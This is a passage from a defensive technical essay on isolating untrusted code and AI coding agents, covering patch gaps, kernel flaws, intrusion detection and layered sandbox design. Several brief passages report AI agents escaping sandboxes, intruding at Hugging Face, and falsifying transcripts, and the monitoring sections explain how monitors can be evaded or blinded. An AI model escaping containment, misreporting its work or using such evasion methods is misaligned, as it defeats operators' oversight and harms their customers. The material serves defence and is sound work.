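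Distributions can get a head start through linux-distros, a private mailing list where researchers report flaws under embargo. Everyone on the list keeps a flaw secret until an agreed date, at most 14 days away. In March 2026 the list's administrator acknowledged on Openwall that the embargo on one flaw had exceeded that limit. The administrator thought it would be counterproductive to insist on the limit because the disclosure date was already fixed, the excess was moderate, and many other parties were involved. A longer embargo gives distributions more time to test, but it also makes a leak more likely and leaves everyone outside the list unprotected for longer.

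### Sandbox products lag behind their engines

Developers of sandbox engines usually publish a fix and its warning on the same day. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that they did so for 15 of 16 flaws in runc, all five in Firecracker and all three in Cloud Hypervisor. The gap for the remaining runc flaw was 26 days. These figures are evidence of orderly disclosure more than of fast repair, because developers hold back the warning until the fix is ready, and the time spent on the repair isn't counted.

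gVisor's developers tend to fix a flaw first and request a CVE much later. For four flaws with CVEs published since 2023, the fixed release came out between 165 and 458 days before the CVE. Anyone who followed the latest release was protected before the flaw had a number. Anyone who stayed on an old version had no warning to act on, although the fix was there for attackers to read.

The products that embed these engines vary far more. Many "pin" the engine, which means they stay on an exact version until somebody changes the setting. Pinning prevents an update from breaking the product, but it also keeps out security fixes.

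| Product | Where the engine comes from | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | The product is the engine | Current |
| microsandbox | A new libkrun every one to three months | Current, but libkrun has no published CVEs to judge by |
| Daytona | runc arrives with Docker | Current |
| arrakis | A version written into an installation script | Cloud Hypervisor 44.0, unchanged for 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted | A default version in e2b's own code | Firecracker 1.14.1, without the PCI fix for at least 44 days |
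| e2b, hosted | Not public | Unknown |

Cloud Hypervisor made 12 releases while arrakis stayed on version 44.0. The fixes arrakis missed included one for the leak through a disk format, which had been available for about 90 days, and one for the use-after-free in the virtual disk, which had been available for about 7 days. The 471 days are therefore the age of the pinned version, not the time arrakis spent with a published, unfixed flaw.

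The preprint also gives 399 days for e2b, which can't be right. That figure is based on e2b adopting Firecracker 1.14.1 on 17 April 2025, but AWS announced that version on 23 January 2026, as the fix for the jailer flaw in 1.14.0. The repository in which e2b publishes its Firecracker builds dates only from 7 December 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *fc-versions* (2025). If 1.14.1 was released when it was announced, as Firecracker's fixes usually are, the pin was at most about four months old. The 44-day figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the date of the pin. OSV.dev's *CVE-2026-5747*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 as affected by the PCI flaw and gives 7 April 2026 as its publication date.

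Products with stronger isolation evidently aren't always patched sooner. Daytona runs privileged containers, the weakest isolation in the comparison, but gets its runc fixes on time through Docker, while arrakis uses a hypervisor and was the furthest behind. An operator choosing a product should ask who updates the engine's version and what prompts them to. An automated job that runs the product's tests on each new engine release would have prevented most of arrakis's delay.

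### Why kernel CVE totals don't measure escape risk

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 Linux kernel CVEs in the 24 months to 20 May 2026, or about 146 a month. Cybernews reported that Depthfirst counted 5,976 between the start of 2026 and late September, or about 680 a month.

People and AI systems are searching harder, and record-keeping is uneven, so the nearly fivefold rise in that time can't mean that Linux became that much more dangerous. For example, the preprint's figure for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks as the US vulnerability database caught up with older entries. The kernel's developers also assign a CVE only after a fix has shipped, so the total counts repairs, most of which are already on any host that runs the newest stable kernel. The total is a better measure of the work facing distributions, which have to add the fixes to older kernels, than of the danger.

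A bug allows an escape only if the faulty code is present on the host, the sandboxed program can reach it, and the flaw gives the attacker something useful. The preprint's examples include two use-after-free bugs in the kernel's vsock code. A container may be able to reach that code on the host, but a program in gVisor or a microVM normally can't. Each bug adds one to the kernel total whichever of these sandboxes an operator runs.

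### How often is a host exposed?

An operator needs to know how many flaws matter on their own hosts. Suppose there are *n* of these a year and each stays open for *d* days. On average, *nd*/365 of them are open at any moment. If they turn up at random, the chance that none is open is exp(−*nd*/365), which gives:

P(exposed at a random moment) ≈ 1 − exp(−*nd*/365)

| Days each flaw stays open | *n* = 4 | *n* = 1 |
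|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 14% | 4% |
| 90 | 63% | 22% |

In 2026, researchers published four ways to attack KVM or the host code around it. No host was vulnerable to all four, and an Intel or AMD host with nested virtualization turned off was vulnerable to only one. Turning off an unused feature can therefore reduce exposure as much as patching several times faster, because exposure depends on the number of vulnerabilities that affect a host (*n*) multiplied by how long each stays open (*d*).

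The formula assumes that flaws arrive independently and at a steady rate. In 2026 they came in clusters, with Copy Fail and Dirty Frag about a week apart. When flaws cluster, their open periods overlap, so the host is exposed for less of the year than the formula predicts, but to several flaws at once. The formula also describes only one host. If an operator patches a large group of hosts gradually, an attacker who can start enough jobs will probably land on one of the last to be patched.

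The value of *d* depends on when the count starts. At the end of October, a host without the PwnEscape fix had been exposed for 16 days counting from the disclosure, or 23 days counting from when the fix was accepted. The earlier date is safer to use because attackers can read fixes too.

The formula leaves out zero-days. Januscape was in the kernel for almost 16 years, but the formula counts only the days after its fix appeared. It also gives the chance of exposure, not escape, since an attacker has to try during that time and other layers may still stop the attack. In the worked threat model, though, someone is always running code on the coding service. At 10,000 jobs a day, a flaw left open on every host for 14 days is exposed to 140,000 jobs.

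### Live patching, host rotation and switching features off

**Live patching** fixes a running kernel without a reboot. The host loads a corrected copy of the faulty function, and the kernel redirects calls to it. This suits small repairs such as Januscape's extra comparison, but is much harder when a fix changes the layout of data the kernel already has in memory. Someone also has to build and test the live patch for the host's exact kernel, so the host may not need to wait for a reboot but still has to wait for its distribution to supply the patch. A kernel live patch doesn't update the VMM or runc, which are separate programs, and it may not remove an attacker who has already taken over the host.

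**Host rotation** replaces the whole machine. The operator builds a new host image with the fixed software, starts new hosts from it, stops sending jobs to the old hosts, and wipes them once their last jobs finish. Rotation can deliver any kind of fix, and it also removes most things an intruder might have left behind. It works well for short agent jobs because old hosts empty quickly. It is awkward when customers' virtual machines run for months, because the operator has to move or interrupt those machines. Rotation also can't fix a kernel flaw until a fixed kernel is available. An operator who rotated Talos hosts every day in the week of the Januscape disclosure would have kept installing the same flaw until Talos released a fixed version.

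**Switching off the affected feature** is usually the quickest of the three because it doesn't depend on a patch. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, advised administrators who couldn't patch immediately to consider turning off nested virtualization wherever they didn't need it. Operators who left it off were also protected from Zapscape, which Kim published later. KVM reads this setting when it loads, so administrators have to stop any running guests before the change can take effect.

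Turning off the faulty code is less useful when every guest needs it. PwnEscape was in ordinary packet handling, and few operators can turn off networking. Operators could apply a temporary packet filter, but otherwise they had to install a fixed kernel and reboot, as iTnews reports.

It makes sense for the coding service to leave nested virtualization off permanently and rotate its hosts whenever a relevant fix appears. Its jobs are short, so it has little need for live patching. If a fix is late, the service can stop accepting new jobs on the affected hosts, which costs money but doesn't depend on anyone else.

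### Finding flaws before they have a patch gap

Fuzzing can find some of the flaws that patching can't address because nobody has reported them. A continuous fuzzer constantly tests the current version of a program, so it can reach unusual combinations of inputs and catch new mistakes soon after developers make them.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found large differences in what each project does publicly:

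- **The Linux kernel** has syzbot, which fuzzes it continuously and reports the results on a public dashboard.
- **gVisor** also has continuous fuzzing and a public dashboard, along with a short fuzzing run before each release and a separate tool for testing its seccomp filters.
- **Cloud Hypervisor** has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated tests only check that they compile.
- **runc** has two, which run on Google's OSS-Fuzz service. They test how it reads user names and configuration data, and so miss the mount handling behind its recent escapes.
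- **Firecracker** and **libkrun** have no public fuzzer. AWS probably fuzzes Firecracker privately, but outsiders can't check.

None of the three microVM engines therefore has a continuous public fuzzer, though all of them rely on KVM, which is part of the kernel. One of Cloud Hypervisor's 18 fuzzing programs tests the virtual disk, where an outside security audit found the use-after-free of May 2026 by hand. Running that program regularly might have found the flaw earlier.

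It is harder to show how much fuzzing reduces the risk. The preprint traced five recent CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. The sample is biased, because gVisor's developers may fix bugs their fuzzer finds without requesting a CVE. A survey cited in the preprint credits Syzkaller, the tool behind syzbot, with finding more than 5,000 bugs. Yet Januscape and PwnEscape remained in a kernel that syzbot tests constantly.

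One reason is that Syzkaller works from descriptions of the calls it should try, so it may not thoroughly test code that nobody has described well. In a research project called KernelGPT, GPT-4 wrote 532 additional descriptions, which led to the discovery of 24 previously unknown kernel bugs. Attackers can use the same method without reporting the bugs they find.

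## What can host auditing and intrusion detection catch?

Defenders can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but they may still be able to notice an attack that uses it. An intrusion detection system records activity on a host and raises an alarm when that activity suggests an intrusion. It often has more than one chance to detect an attack, because attackers explore the sandbox before they escape and use the host afterwards. The escape itself is the hardest part to catch, since it can take less than a second and may leave no record.

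### Where a monitor can attach to the kernel

The Linux audit system is part of the kernel. An administrator loads rules such as "record every change to this file" or "record every use of this system call". When a system call that matches a rule finishes, the kernel records the call, its result, the process and the user, and a background program writes the record to disk. Audit has no namespace of its own, so one set of rules covers the host and every container on it.

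eBPF is more flexible. It lets an administrator load a small program into the running kernel and attach it to a chosen point, where it runs every time the kernel gets there. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and won't touch memory it shouldn't. Falco and Tetragon, two open-source monitors, both use eBPF. Tetragon's *Hook points* describes several places to attach. Tracepoints are places that the kernel's developers marked for this purpose and keep stable between versions. A kprobe can attach to any kernel function, but it may stop working when a new kernel version changes that function.

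A monitor can also attach to the kernel's access checks, the Linux Security Module hooks that AppArmor and SELinux use. The kernel calls the file-open hook after it has copied the path from the program's memory and found the file, so the monitor receives the file that the kernel is about to open, not just the name that the program supplied. The monitor can also refuse the operation. This feature is switched off on some hosts, where the operator has to change the kernel's boot settings and restart the machine to use it.

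### From an opened file to an alert

Suppose a program in a container opens /etc/shadow, the file in which Linux keeps its users' hashed passwords. According to Falco's *Kernel Events*, an event like this one goes through the following steps:

1. The program makes the system call. Falco's driver, normally an eBPF program, is attached to the kernel's tracepoints for system calls and runs as part of the call.
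2. The driver writes an event to a buffer. The event starts with the time in nanoseconds, the thread's number, the event's length and type, and the number of parameters. The parameters follow, including the path.
3. Falco's main process, which runs in user mode, reads the event from the buffer. It adds details such as the parent process and the container, which it has worked out largely from earlier events.
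4. Falco compares the event with its rules. Opening /etc/shadow should match a standard rule called "Read sensitive file untrusted".
5. Falco sends an alert to a log or over the network.

By default, Falco records only the system calls that it needs for its rules and to track processes. It leaves out some very common calls, such as write, because recording everything can slow the host down. Even so, a sample log in Falco's *Troubleshooting* shows a 96-processor machine producing about 93,000 events a second, all of which went through a single thread.

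Filtering events inside the kernel would reduce that load, but the monitored program has to wait while the filter runs, and the filter can't easily relate one event to another. Tetragon still does much of its filtering in the kernel. An example policy in its documentation attaches to the access check for opening files and reports an event only when the program *cat* opens one of two password files. According to Tetragon's *Concepts*, Tetragon then exports the events as JSON, a common text format, or over a network interface.

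### gVisor's own stream of events

Neither method works on a program inside gVisor, because the Sentry answers the program's system calls before they reach the host's kernel. The Sentry therefore has its own trace points. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* says they cover every system call and other important events, such as the start of a container.

When a shell in the sandbox starts another program, the Sentry reaches the trace point for that call, records the program's path and arguments, and sends the event through a local socket to a monitoring process on the host. One such process can serve every sandbox on the machine. *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) describes an attacker who has taken over a web server, writes a script to a temporary folder, and tries to make it executable. The monitoring process has no record of the web server doing this before, so it raises an alert and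 can also kill the container.

The same action by a coding agent would mean nothing, since coding agents write scripts and make them executable all day.

Whether the stream is complete depends on a few settings. It covers the whole run only if the operator turns on monitoring when the sandbox starts. If the monitoring process stops responding, the Sentry retries a set number of times and then drops the event. A high number of retries can delay the program considerably, according to gVisor. Another setting lets a sandbox start even when the monitoring process can't be reached. For hostile code, the operator should leave that setting off and treat dropped events as a reason to stop the job.

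For several years Falco could read this stream directly. InfoQ's *Falco Supports gVisor* (2022) describes how engineers from Google and Sysdig connected the two. Falco's developers removed the connection in version 0.44.0, released on 26 May 2026 (Falco, 2026), because few people seemed to use it, gVisor did not supply all the information that Falco's events need, and the code was a burden to maintain. gVisor still produces the stream, but operators who want to apply Falco's rules to it must now stay on an older version of Falco or write the connecting software.

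The stream also covers only the sandboxed program, not gVisor itself. An attacker who took over the Sentry could presumably send whatever events they liked, so the operator needs a second monitor on the host to watch the Sentry process.

### What the host can record for each design

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran their heavier workload 100 times in each sandbox and recorded the total number of system calls that the sandbox made to the host.

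| Sandbox | Calls to the host | What those calls are | What a host monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container (Daytona) | 908,163 | The program's own calls | Little, apart from the gaps described below |
| gVisor | 1,300,859 | The Sentry's calls | What the program asked the Sentry to do |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 16,658 | The VMM's calls | Everything inside the guest |
| MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 2,658 | The VMM's calls | Everything inside the guest |

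Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against comparing the totals as measures of security, but the totals do indicate how much a monitor would have to sort through. In a container, an escape attempt may be a few unusual calls among nearly a million ordinary ones. The attempt is at least visible to the monitor, along with everything the attacker did beforehand.

Those records also help check an agent's account of what it did. If an agent falsifies its transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did, comparing the transcript with the host's record of each program started in a container, or with gVisor's stream, would expose the discrepancy. A microVM's host has no record of the programs started inside the VM.

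Suspicious behavior is much easier to spot on a microVM's host. Firecracker makes very few kinds of system call, so a Firecracker process that starts a shell or opens an unfamiliar file stands out. Firecracker's seccomp filter should block most such calls, but a blocked call should still raise an alarm.

This works against an attacker who breaks into the VMM. It is much less useful against flaws in the host's kernel, such as Januscape, ITScape and PwnEscape, because exploiting them may never cause the VMM to make an unusual system call.

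Failed attempts are easier to notice because they often crash the sandbox or the host, as they did in SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test. Operators tend to treat a crash as a reliability problem and restart the job, but on a host that runs untrusted code they should keep the crash report, identify which guests were running, and investigate before running the same job on another host.

An operator can also run a monitor inside the guest, where the guest's kernel handles system calls. Anyone with root in the guest can turn the monitor off or falsify its output, and many coding agents have root from the start. The monitor may still capture the early stages of an attack if it sends its records out of the guest immediately.

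### How the record can be wrong

A monitor that reads a system call's arguments from the program's memory can record the wrong values. For example, another thread in the program may change a file path after the monitor reads it but before the kernel does, so the log names a harmless file although the kernel opened a different one. Garfinkel described this and related problems in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), and Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that these problems defeated several real security tools. The weakness persists, and Cisco (2025) discusses it after presenting a simple eBPF program that logs opened files. Tetragon's *Tracing Policy* warns that policy writers need to know the kernel well enough to avoid it.

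A monitor can avoid the problem by reading the path at the access check, after the kernel has made its own copy. The audit system also records the kernel's copy.

The kernel does some work without a matching system call. With io_uring, a program puts requests into memory that it shares with the kernel, so a monitor that watches for the ordinary calls to open or read a file misses these requests. A program can also map a file into its memory and then read it with ordinary processor instructions. Access checks help here too, because the kernel makes the same check on opening a file with or without io_uring. Disabling an interface is simpler than monitoring it when the sandboxed programs don't need it.

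Copy Fail is harder to detect because the exploit changed a file's cached copy without requesting a write to the file. An audit rule that watched the file for changes would have recorded nothing, but an alarm on unusual socket types would have caught the exploit.

An attacker who controls the host's kernel controls every monitor on that host, since they all get their events from that kernel. The usual defense is to send each record to another machine as soon as the monitor produces it. The attacker can't change records that have already left the host, although anything sent after the takeover may be false. The receiving machine should also raise an alarm when a host stops sending records.

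Monitors also lose events. If events arrive faster than Falco can process them, the buffer fills up and the kernel discards new ones. Falco checks for this every second and can ignore it, log it, send an alert or shut itself down. Shutting down makes sense only if the host also stops taking jobs, because otherwise the code keeps running with no monitor. Tetragon keeps a table of which process opened which network connection, because Linux often handles network traffic outside the process that asked for it. When many connections open in a short time, old entries drop out of the table, and Tetragon may then attribute traffic to the wrong process, which on a shared host could belong to a different customer.

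The monitor itself can also have bugs. In version 0.44.0, Falco's developers fixed two rules for well-known privilege escalations so that they "now actually fire". The rules had checked the process's current user ID, which the attack changes, and now check the ID the user logged in with. The same release made Falco reject misspelled settings in rules, which it had silently ignored, and fixed a crash that could disable every Falco monitor on clusters with a recent version of the container software.

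An operator who had installed those two rules could not tell from a log with no alerts that they were useless. Falco comes with a tool that deliberately carries out suspicious actions and reports whether the expected rule triggered. It makes sense to run this tool inside the real sandbox whenever the monitor, the rules or the kernel changes.

### Detection by rule and by learned profile

Falco's rules describe actions that their writers consider suspicious. One rule added in version 0.44.0 flags containers that access sensitive paths on the host, which a sandboxed job should never do. Another flags network tools that start while the package manager npm is installing a package, a common sign that the package is malicious. A coding agent may trigger the npm rule several times a day because some legitimate packages download files when they install.

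Much of the work on rules is adding exceptions. The same release stopped one rule from flagging a particular database product and another from flagging a security scanner. Rules can also miss a known attack that is slightly disguised, though they can undo simple disguises with functions that ignore the difference between upper and lower case or decode encoded text before comparing it (Douglas, 2024).

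Rules for new attacks also take time to arrive. Falco's updater used to check for new rules every six hours but now checks once a week by default, partly because the developers rarely publish any. Operators who want protection during a patch gap will often have to write the rule themselves.

Learned profiles of a program's normal behavior can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, because they do not need a description of it. The idea goes back to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), in which Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls of programs such as sendmail, a mail server. They ignored the arguments and collected the short sequences of calls that occurred in normal use. Attacks produced sequences that were not in the collection, and they used the number of these mismatches as the alarm. But learned profiles also flag harmless behavior that is new, and Wagner and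 Soto showed in 2002 that an attacker who knows the profile can sometimes avoid detection by using only sequences it contains.

A profile works best for a program that repeatedly does the same few things. Sendmail was a reasonable example, and a VMM is a better one. A coding agent is close to the worst case, because its jobs vary so much that a profile broad enough to cover them all would let an attacker do a lot undetected.

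Published error rates for these methods are a poor guide to how they would perform on agent jobs. Many come from ADFA-LD, a public collection of system call traces that Creech and Hu released in 2013. Its 4,372 ordinary traces for measuring false alarms were all recorded on a server with a limited range of activity. A detector that raised no false alarms on these traces could still have a false alarm rate as high as about one in 1,500, at 95% confidence, which is far too high, as the next calculation shows.

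### Why most alarms are false

Real escape attempts are rare among ordinary jobs, and this limits what any detector can do. Axelsson made the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Let *p* be the share of runs that contain a real attempt, *d* the chance that the detector catches one, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm on an innocent run. Then:

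P(attempt is real, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one run in a million contains a real escape attempt, and the detector catches 99% of these attempts. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every attempt caught.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
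| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 50% |

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the last column. Almost everything depends on the false alarms.

The coding service in the worked threat model takes 100 days to complete a million runs, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms a day. One person could investigate that many, but would dismiss about a thousand in a row before the first real alarm, and would probably not examine that one very carefully. Staff can misjudge a real alarm even without having seen so many false ones, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

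The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it applies to runs or to events. The machine in Falco's sample log handled about eight billion events a day, so a detector that judged each event separately and was wrong about one in a million would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day on that host alone. Axelsson also calculated rates per record, assuming a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. He found that even if a detector caught all 20, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

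Detectors are more useful when they respond to things an innocent job never does. The sandbox boundary is a good place for them because strange behaviour is normal inside the sandbox, but a virtual machine monitor (VMM) has no innocent reason to start a shell. An operator can also plant a decoy, such as a password that works nowhere and that no task needs. An agent that searches a whole disk may read the password by accident, so the alarm should go off when somebody tries to use it rather than when it is read.

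Requiring two weak signals together can also reduce false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and they are independent, both will go off on about one in a million innocent runs. In practice they are rarely independent. For example, a job that debugs a container tool might set off half the rules at once.

The base rate also changes. One attempt in a million may be about right for ordinary customers, but the rate can temporarily rise a thousandfold once somebody publishes a working exploit or an agent starts attacking. An alarm that would almost certainly have been false a week earlier could then have an even chance of being real.

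### What to stop automatically

An alarm that is usually false can still justify automatic action if a mistake costs little. Pausing ten innocent jobs out of 10,000 each day is a small annoyance, and the service can run most of them again. Shutting down a host interrupts every customer on it, so that needs better evidence. The coding service might arrange it like this:

| Evidence | Automatic response | Cost of a mistake |
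|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity inside one sandbox | Pause the job and cut its network connection | One late job |
| A forbidden call by a VMM or the Sentry, or use of a decoy password | Cut off the host, send it no more jobs and cancel its credentials | Every job on the host fails |
| The same strong evidence on several hosts | Stop all jobs of that kind | Much of the service stops |

The service's operators should agree on these responses in advance, because few employees will want to stop the whole service on their own judgement.

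Refusing an action is better than killing the program afterwards, because the kill may come too late. Haesbaert, writing for the security company Elastic, explains that an eBPF program at an access check can make the system call fail with an ordinary permission error. Not all kernels and processors support this, so Elastic considered a kill signal as a fallback. According to Tetragon's documentation, however, killing a process in the middle of a write doesn't guarantee that the data stay out of the file. Falco reacts later still, because it reads events from a buffer while the program keeps running.

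Another approach is to check the agent's request before anything runs. Prempti, a tool that Falco's developers introduced in 2026, intercepts each tool call by a coding agent and applies Falco's rules to it. According to Falco's documentation, Prempti then allows the call, blocks it and tells the agent why, or asks the user. This is useful against mistakes, and the explanation helps an honest agent choose another method. It is weaker against an attacker, because the program that a request starts can do things the request doesn't mention. A dishonest agent can also use the explanations to learn the rules.

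### What to preserve

Wiping the host is the quickest way to remove an intruder, but it also destroys the evidence. Without that evidence, the operator may not find out which flaw the attacker used, and the replacement host will have the same flaw. A service that rotates its hosts automatically needs a way to exempt a suspect host so that its evidence is preserved.

If the sandbox is a microVM, the operator can pause it and save its memory and disk. The memory may contain an exploit that the attacker never wrote to disk. The operator should also keep the agent's transcript, the host's memory where possible, and the proxy and network logs, which are harder for the attacker to change because they are on other machines.

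Falco can save a detailed recording of system calls. According to CNCF's *Falco Links Real-Time Detection with Forensic-Level Analysis in the Cloud Native Stack* (2025), it now does so only when chosen rules go off, which keeps the files small. If none of those rules goes off, Falco saves no recording, so the operator still needs an ordinary log of basic events, such as which programs started and which connections they opened. Version 0.44.0 also added an optional size limit for each recording, since one without a limit could fill the disk. A limit set too low may cut off events an investigator needs.

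### Detection has to be faster than the attack

Detection prevents harm only if defenders notice the attack and respond before the attacker finishes. How much time they have depends mostly on how prepared the attacker is.

An attacker with a finished exploit may need only seconds to escape, which is too little time for anyone to respond to an alert. Only rules enforced inside the kernel could prevent the escape, and only if the exploit has to do something they forbid. Monitoring can still limit what the attacker does after escaping.

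An attacker who still has to find a flaw is slower. The agent in the Trail of Bits test spent about 12 hours on its last escape. Even so, the host might record nothing unusual until the agent starts to test its exploit, because reading open-source code looks much like ordinary work for a coding agent. Limiting how long each job may run would help, because an agent that loses its memory after an hour can't carry out a 12-hour search unless it can save notes somewhere.

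After an escape, the attacker usually needs more time to reach anything valuable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to do this at Hugging Face, so an operator who cut off the affected hosts within an hour of the first sign of the intrusion could have stopped most of it.

An operator can measure response time by triggering a harmless test alarm from inside a sandbox, without warning staff, and timing how long it takes for the job to stop. Some tests should be at night and at weekends, when the response is likely to be slowest.

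## How many layers are enough?

An operator who has chosen a boundary, a patching routine and some alarms still has to decide whether to spend more, and on what. One way is to estimate the expected loss in a year:

Expected loss = P(all layers fail) × P(detection doesn't stop the attacker in time) × blast radius

A layer is any defence that an attacker has to defeat to escape. The blast radius is what the attacker can reach after escaping. To use the blast radius in a calculation, the operator has to express it as a number, such as a sum of money or a count of customers whose data the attacker could copy.

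Suppose a company estimates a 0.70% chance that an attacker gets through all its layers in a year, expects to stop half of such attackers in time, and would lose $10 million to any it didn't stop. Its expected loss is about $35,000 a year. Halving any of these three factors halves the loss, so the company can look for the cheapest one to halve.

The detection factor has to describe attackers who have already escaped. Staff may catch nine in ten attackers during a drill inside the sandbox, but an attacker who has taken over the host's kernel also controls the monitors on that host. The average loss is also misleading, because this company loses nothing in most years and $10 million about once in 285 years. If losing $10 million would bankrupt the company, it should limit the damage a single escape can do, whatever the average is.

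### When layers fail together

The chance that two layers both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. An operator can use the second layer's ordinary failure rate in this calculation only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other. If two independent layers each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail in that year is 0.25%.

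Reliability engineers use a simple model for layers that aren't independent. Let *p* be the chance that a layer fails in a year, and *b* the fraction of its failures whose cause defeats every layer at once. Each layer then fails by itself with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and all of them fail together with probability *bp*. For two layers:

P = ((1 − *b*)*p*)² + *bp*

With *p* at 5% and *b* at 10%, each layer fails by itself 4.5% of the time. The chance that two layers both fail this way is 4.5% squared, or 0.20%. Shared causes add 0.50%, for a total of 0.70%.

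| Design | Chance that all layers fail in a year |
|---|---|
| One layer | 5% |
| Two layers, *b* = 10% | 0.70% |
| Three layers, *b* = 10% | 0.51% |
| Two layers, *b* = 5% | 0.48% |
| Two independent layers | 0.25% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *b* for a real sandbox, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. The second layer reduces the risk a lot, the third reduces it much less, and a fourth would barely change it, because shared causes contribute 0.50% however many layers there are. Halving *b* reduces the risk slightly more than adding the third layer does, and leaves the operator with one fewer layer to maintain.

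For some common pairs of layers, 10% is probably far too low. Researchers reported six flaws in 2026 that let a guest attack host code in KVM, a VMM or the network path. Four were in the host's kernel, underneath the jailer, and two were in a VMM, where a jail could contain the damage. If that ratio were typical, *b* for a VMM and its jailer would be about 67%, and the two layers together would fail 3.4% of the time instead of 0.70%. Six flaws are a tiny sample, and most of the four kernel flaws depend on features that an operator can turn off. Still, counting the jailer as a full second layer assumes a much smaller *b* than these flaws suggest.

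### What real layers share

| Layers | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| A container's namespaces and its seccomp filter | A flaw in the host's kernel |
| A VMM and its jailer | A flaw in the host's kernel, including KVM |
| gVisor's Sentry and the restrictions around it | A flaw in the host code that intercepts calls, or in the processor |
| A container and the microVM around it | A harmful request that both of them pass on |
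| A sandbox host and a firewall on another machine | A stolen password, a shared management system, or one person's mistake |

A jailer, a seccomp filter and KVM are not three independent defences, because they all depend on the same kernel. Separate hosts share less, so an attacker who controls one host's kernel still needs a way into the next machine, and a flaw in the first kernel may not provide it. Using different kernels also helps, because a bug in Linux is unlikely to exist in an independently written kernel.

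gVisor's design relies on that last argument, since gVisor's developers consider the Sentry unlikely to have the same flaws as the host's kernel. But an attacker can also use two different flaws, one after the other, and the model counts that in its first term.

Vercel's sandbox shows another way that layers can protect less than their number suggests. Besides the container and the microVM, it has a firewall outside the microVM that intercepts outgoing connections, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*. The PwnEscape leak still worked there, because the container and the microVM are both supposed to pass network packets along, so a malformed packet could reach the host's kernel without either of them failing. An operator should trace a particular attack and count only the layers it would have to break.

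Layers can also fail together when the same people set them up. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet applied to every run, and a second hypervisor set up under the same misunderstanding would have had the same open connection. It helps to have someone other than the designer check the outermost layer.

### The minimums that operators set for themselves

Allclair and Kaczorowski (2018) write in *Exploring container security* that Google aims to protect every trust boundary (a point where more trusted code meets less trusted code) with at least two different security boundaries. An attacker has to defeat both. They count a container as one boundary, so by this rule a container alone is never enough for untrusted code.

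gVisor is meant to provide both. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls it a two-layer sandbox, with the Sentry as the first layer and Linux's own restrictions on the Sentry as the second. An attacker who takes over the Sentry has not escaped by this definition until they affect the host as well. The developers also give each component fewer privileges the closer it is to the untrusted program. The Gofer, for example, can open files but can't use the host's network, so gVisor's developers expect that an attacker who took it over would still have no network access.

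Google doesn't put two strong boundaries around every job. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2026, explains that many internal jobs share a machine with only ordinary process isolation between them. Google allows this for programs that it built from reviewed code and that don't process untrusted data. A job that runs other people's code or converts their videos must run in a sandbox such as gVisor, which can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage.

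In its bulletin on the three runc escapes, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), AWS states that it doesn't count containers as a security boundary or use them to keep customers apart. The escapes therefore didn't put its customers at risk from each other. AWS does still use the features that containers are built from as an inner layer inside each Lambda function's microVM, according to its *Serverless and Containers*.

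That policy also gave AWS time to patch. AWS had patched versions of runc available for most services on the day of the bulletin, 5 November 2025, but parts of its machine learning service did not get them until 25 November. A three-week delay would be alarming if runc were all that separated one customer from another. An operator can set a longer patch deadline for an inner layer if a sound outer layer surrounds it, and should keep the shortest deadlines for the code that any customer's attack would have to get through.

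An extra layer can slow programs considerably, which is one reason operators stop at two. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that opening and closing a file through gVisor's Gofer took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container, although simple system calls took only 2.2 times as long. gVisor has changed since, so these figures are out of date. But the separation of Sentry and Gofer caused much of the delay in opening and closing files, and turning on directfs gives up part of that separation.

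### Bounties as evidence of an attacker's costs

The method requires a value for *p*, and the price of an escape is an obvious place to look for one. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, which pays for previously unknown flaws in KVM. Contestants book time on a physical machine that runs a single guest and try to attack the host from inside that guest.

| Result in kvmCTF | Reward |
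|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing anywhere in the host's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading anywhere in the host's memory | $50,000 |
| Writing at a limited range of addresses | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| Reading at a limited range of addresses | $10,000 |

Other programmes pay similar or smaller amounts. At its 2025 hacking contest, the Zero Day Initiative offered $40,000 for an escape from Oracle's VirtualBox and up to $250,000 for one from Microsoft's Hyper-V. Vercel set aside $1 million and offered up to $50,000 for a flaw that exposed another customer's data. It paid only for live demonstrations.

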